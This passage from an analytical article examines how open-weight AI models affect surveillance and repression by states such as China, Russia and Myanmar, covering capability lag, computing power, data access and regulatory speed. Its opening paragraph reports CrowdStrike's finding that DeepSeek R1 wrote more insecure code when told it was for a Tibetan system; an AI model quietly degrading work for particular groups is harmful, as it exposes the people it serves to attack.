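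Some effects of political training are harder to find. The security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code, varying details of the request that should have made no difference. Normally about 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow the party line. Whatever the cause, a Tibetan group that used R1 to build a website might get one that was easier for the police to break into.

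Russia also wants to export models with political values. In June 2026 a senior executive of the state-controlled bank Sberbank offered Russian models to developing countries and said they would respect "local values". An autocrat might want a chatbot that agrees with him, though Global Voices doubts that Russia's models are good enough to attract many buyers.

### Four months behind, with a millionth of the power

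Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Researchers often measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Recent estimates suggest that this length doubles about every four months, so the best open model could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed one could, such as eight hours instead of sixteen.

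Home users are further behind because the best open models do not fit on their computers. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, while a powerful gaming graphics card has 24 or 32. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for such a card trailed the best ones by up to a year. A year is three doublings, so the home user's model would manage a two-hour task.

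The difference in computing power is much larger. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, draws about 946 megawatts. That is nearly a million times the power of a strong home computer, which draws about one kilowatt. The data centre's owner could therefore run something like a million copies of a model for each one that a person runs at home, though this comparison is rough because some of the electricity goes to cooling and the chips differ in efficiency.

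Colossus 2 belongs to an American company, and no secret police force is known to have anything like it. A more realistic comparison is with the 8,100 chips that could read everyone's messages in a country of 1.4 billion people. At about 1.2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 times as much as a home computer. A thousand dissidents who pooled their home computers would draw a tenth as much power, but the surveillance is meant to stop them from finding and trusting each other in the first place.

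How much computing power matters depends on the task. A journalist can search a leaked archive on one computer, and a thousand more would only make the search faster. Translating a message or disguising one's writing style also takes very little computing power. The police need much more because they have to watch everybody to find a few people. Open models can therefore help citizens much more than their share of the world's chips would suggest. They help citizens least when both sides are doing the same thing, such as producing propaganda or searching each other's software for flaws, because the side that can run more copies has a large advantage.

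### What the weights do not include

A surveillance system needs data as well as software, and an open model provides only the software. Moscow had more than 220,000 video devices connected to a single data centre in 2023, according to research by the journalist Andrei Zakharov cited by Global Voices. A Muscovite who downloads a face-recognition model gets no access to their footage. A police officer could find out where she went last Tuesday, but she could not find out where he went, even if she filmed her own street. She would still live in the kind of city David Brin describes, where all the pictures go to police headquarters.

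Governments also have records, such as tax files, passport photographs, phone logs and lists of people who receive benefits, which they can use to check a model's guesses. If a model finds a face in a crowd, the passport office can supply a name and address. Leaks sometimes give citizens some of these records, but the government's copy is complete and kept up to date.

The police can also act on what they learn. In June 2026 a Russian court sentenced a 15-year-old girl, Sonya, to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop that officers were monitoring. Her case required a camera but no sophisticated software.

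Venezuela's opposition had the opposite problem after the 2024 election. Its volunteers collected printed results from more than 80% of the voting machines and published scans online, which showed that Maduro had lost by a wide margin. He still stayed in office until American forces captured him about 17 months later. A better AI model would not have helped the opposition much, because it already had the evidence and lacked only a way to enforce the result.

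Published evidence can still help persuade police and soldiers to change sides, but only while the ruler depends on them.

### What open models still change

Open weights make everyone less dependent on suppliers, which helped Hugging Face but also helps autocrats. Under pressure from the United States, Sandvine stopped supplying Pakistan with internet monitoring technology, and Pakistan had to find another company. If the government had been running a downloaded model on its own computers, there would have been no contract to cancel. Geedge took over in 2023 and made the system more powerful, so cutting off a supplier may only help a competitor.

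Openness also makes inspection easier. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded version of R1 so that filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results. A small country considering a foreign model for its courts could hire experts to run similar tests. It would find a Geedge gateway harder to inspect, because Geedge keeps its main software secret and updates it from China. But inspecting an open model doesn't show what a government does with it, and a secret police force will not publish its own version.

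Weaker states may gain the most. A country with no leading AI company can use an open model to translate documents, find flaws in its software or defend its power grid, and neither the US nor China can switch the model off. This independence also makes it harder for one state to dominate the rest. But a small dictatorship gains it too, and could monitor its citizens without letting a Chinese company manage its network.

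The spread of open models tends to narrow the gap between strong and weak states. But its effect inside each country depends much more on who controls the cameras, records and police.

### How quickly laws can respond

Finished surveillance systems spread fairly slowly. Geedge had about five known foreign customers seven years after it was founded. In Myanmar it had to send technicians, inspect server rooms and install equipment in 26 data centres, and the junta was supposed to pay for engineers to stay after the warranty expired. A government that wants to stop such an export has months or years to sanction the company, block the sale of parts or warn the telecommunications firms involved.

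An open model can reach every country within hours. If open models stay four months behind closed ones, then when a new closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, lawmakers have about four months to act before people can download something similar. Few legislatures work that fast. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans took effect 46 months later, in February 2025.

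Even changes to export rules, which officials can make without a new law, took longer than four months. American officials took a year, from October 2022 to October 2023, to close the loophole that let Nvidia sell the A800 to China. Dictatorships do not have to wait for legislation. Myanmar's junta began testing the Geedge system more than two years before it passed a cybersecurity law in January 2025 that gave it broad powers over the internet.

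Laws about how governments use AI do not need updating for each new model. The European Union's restrictions on live face recognition apply to any software the police use, open or closed. But most of the Asia-Pacific region, where Chinese companies are selling surveillance systems, has few such rules, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation.
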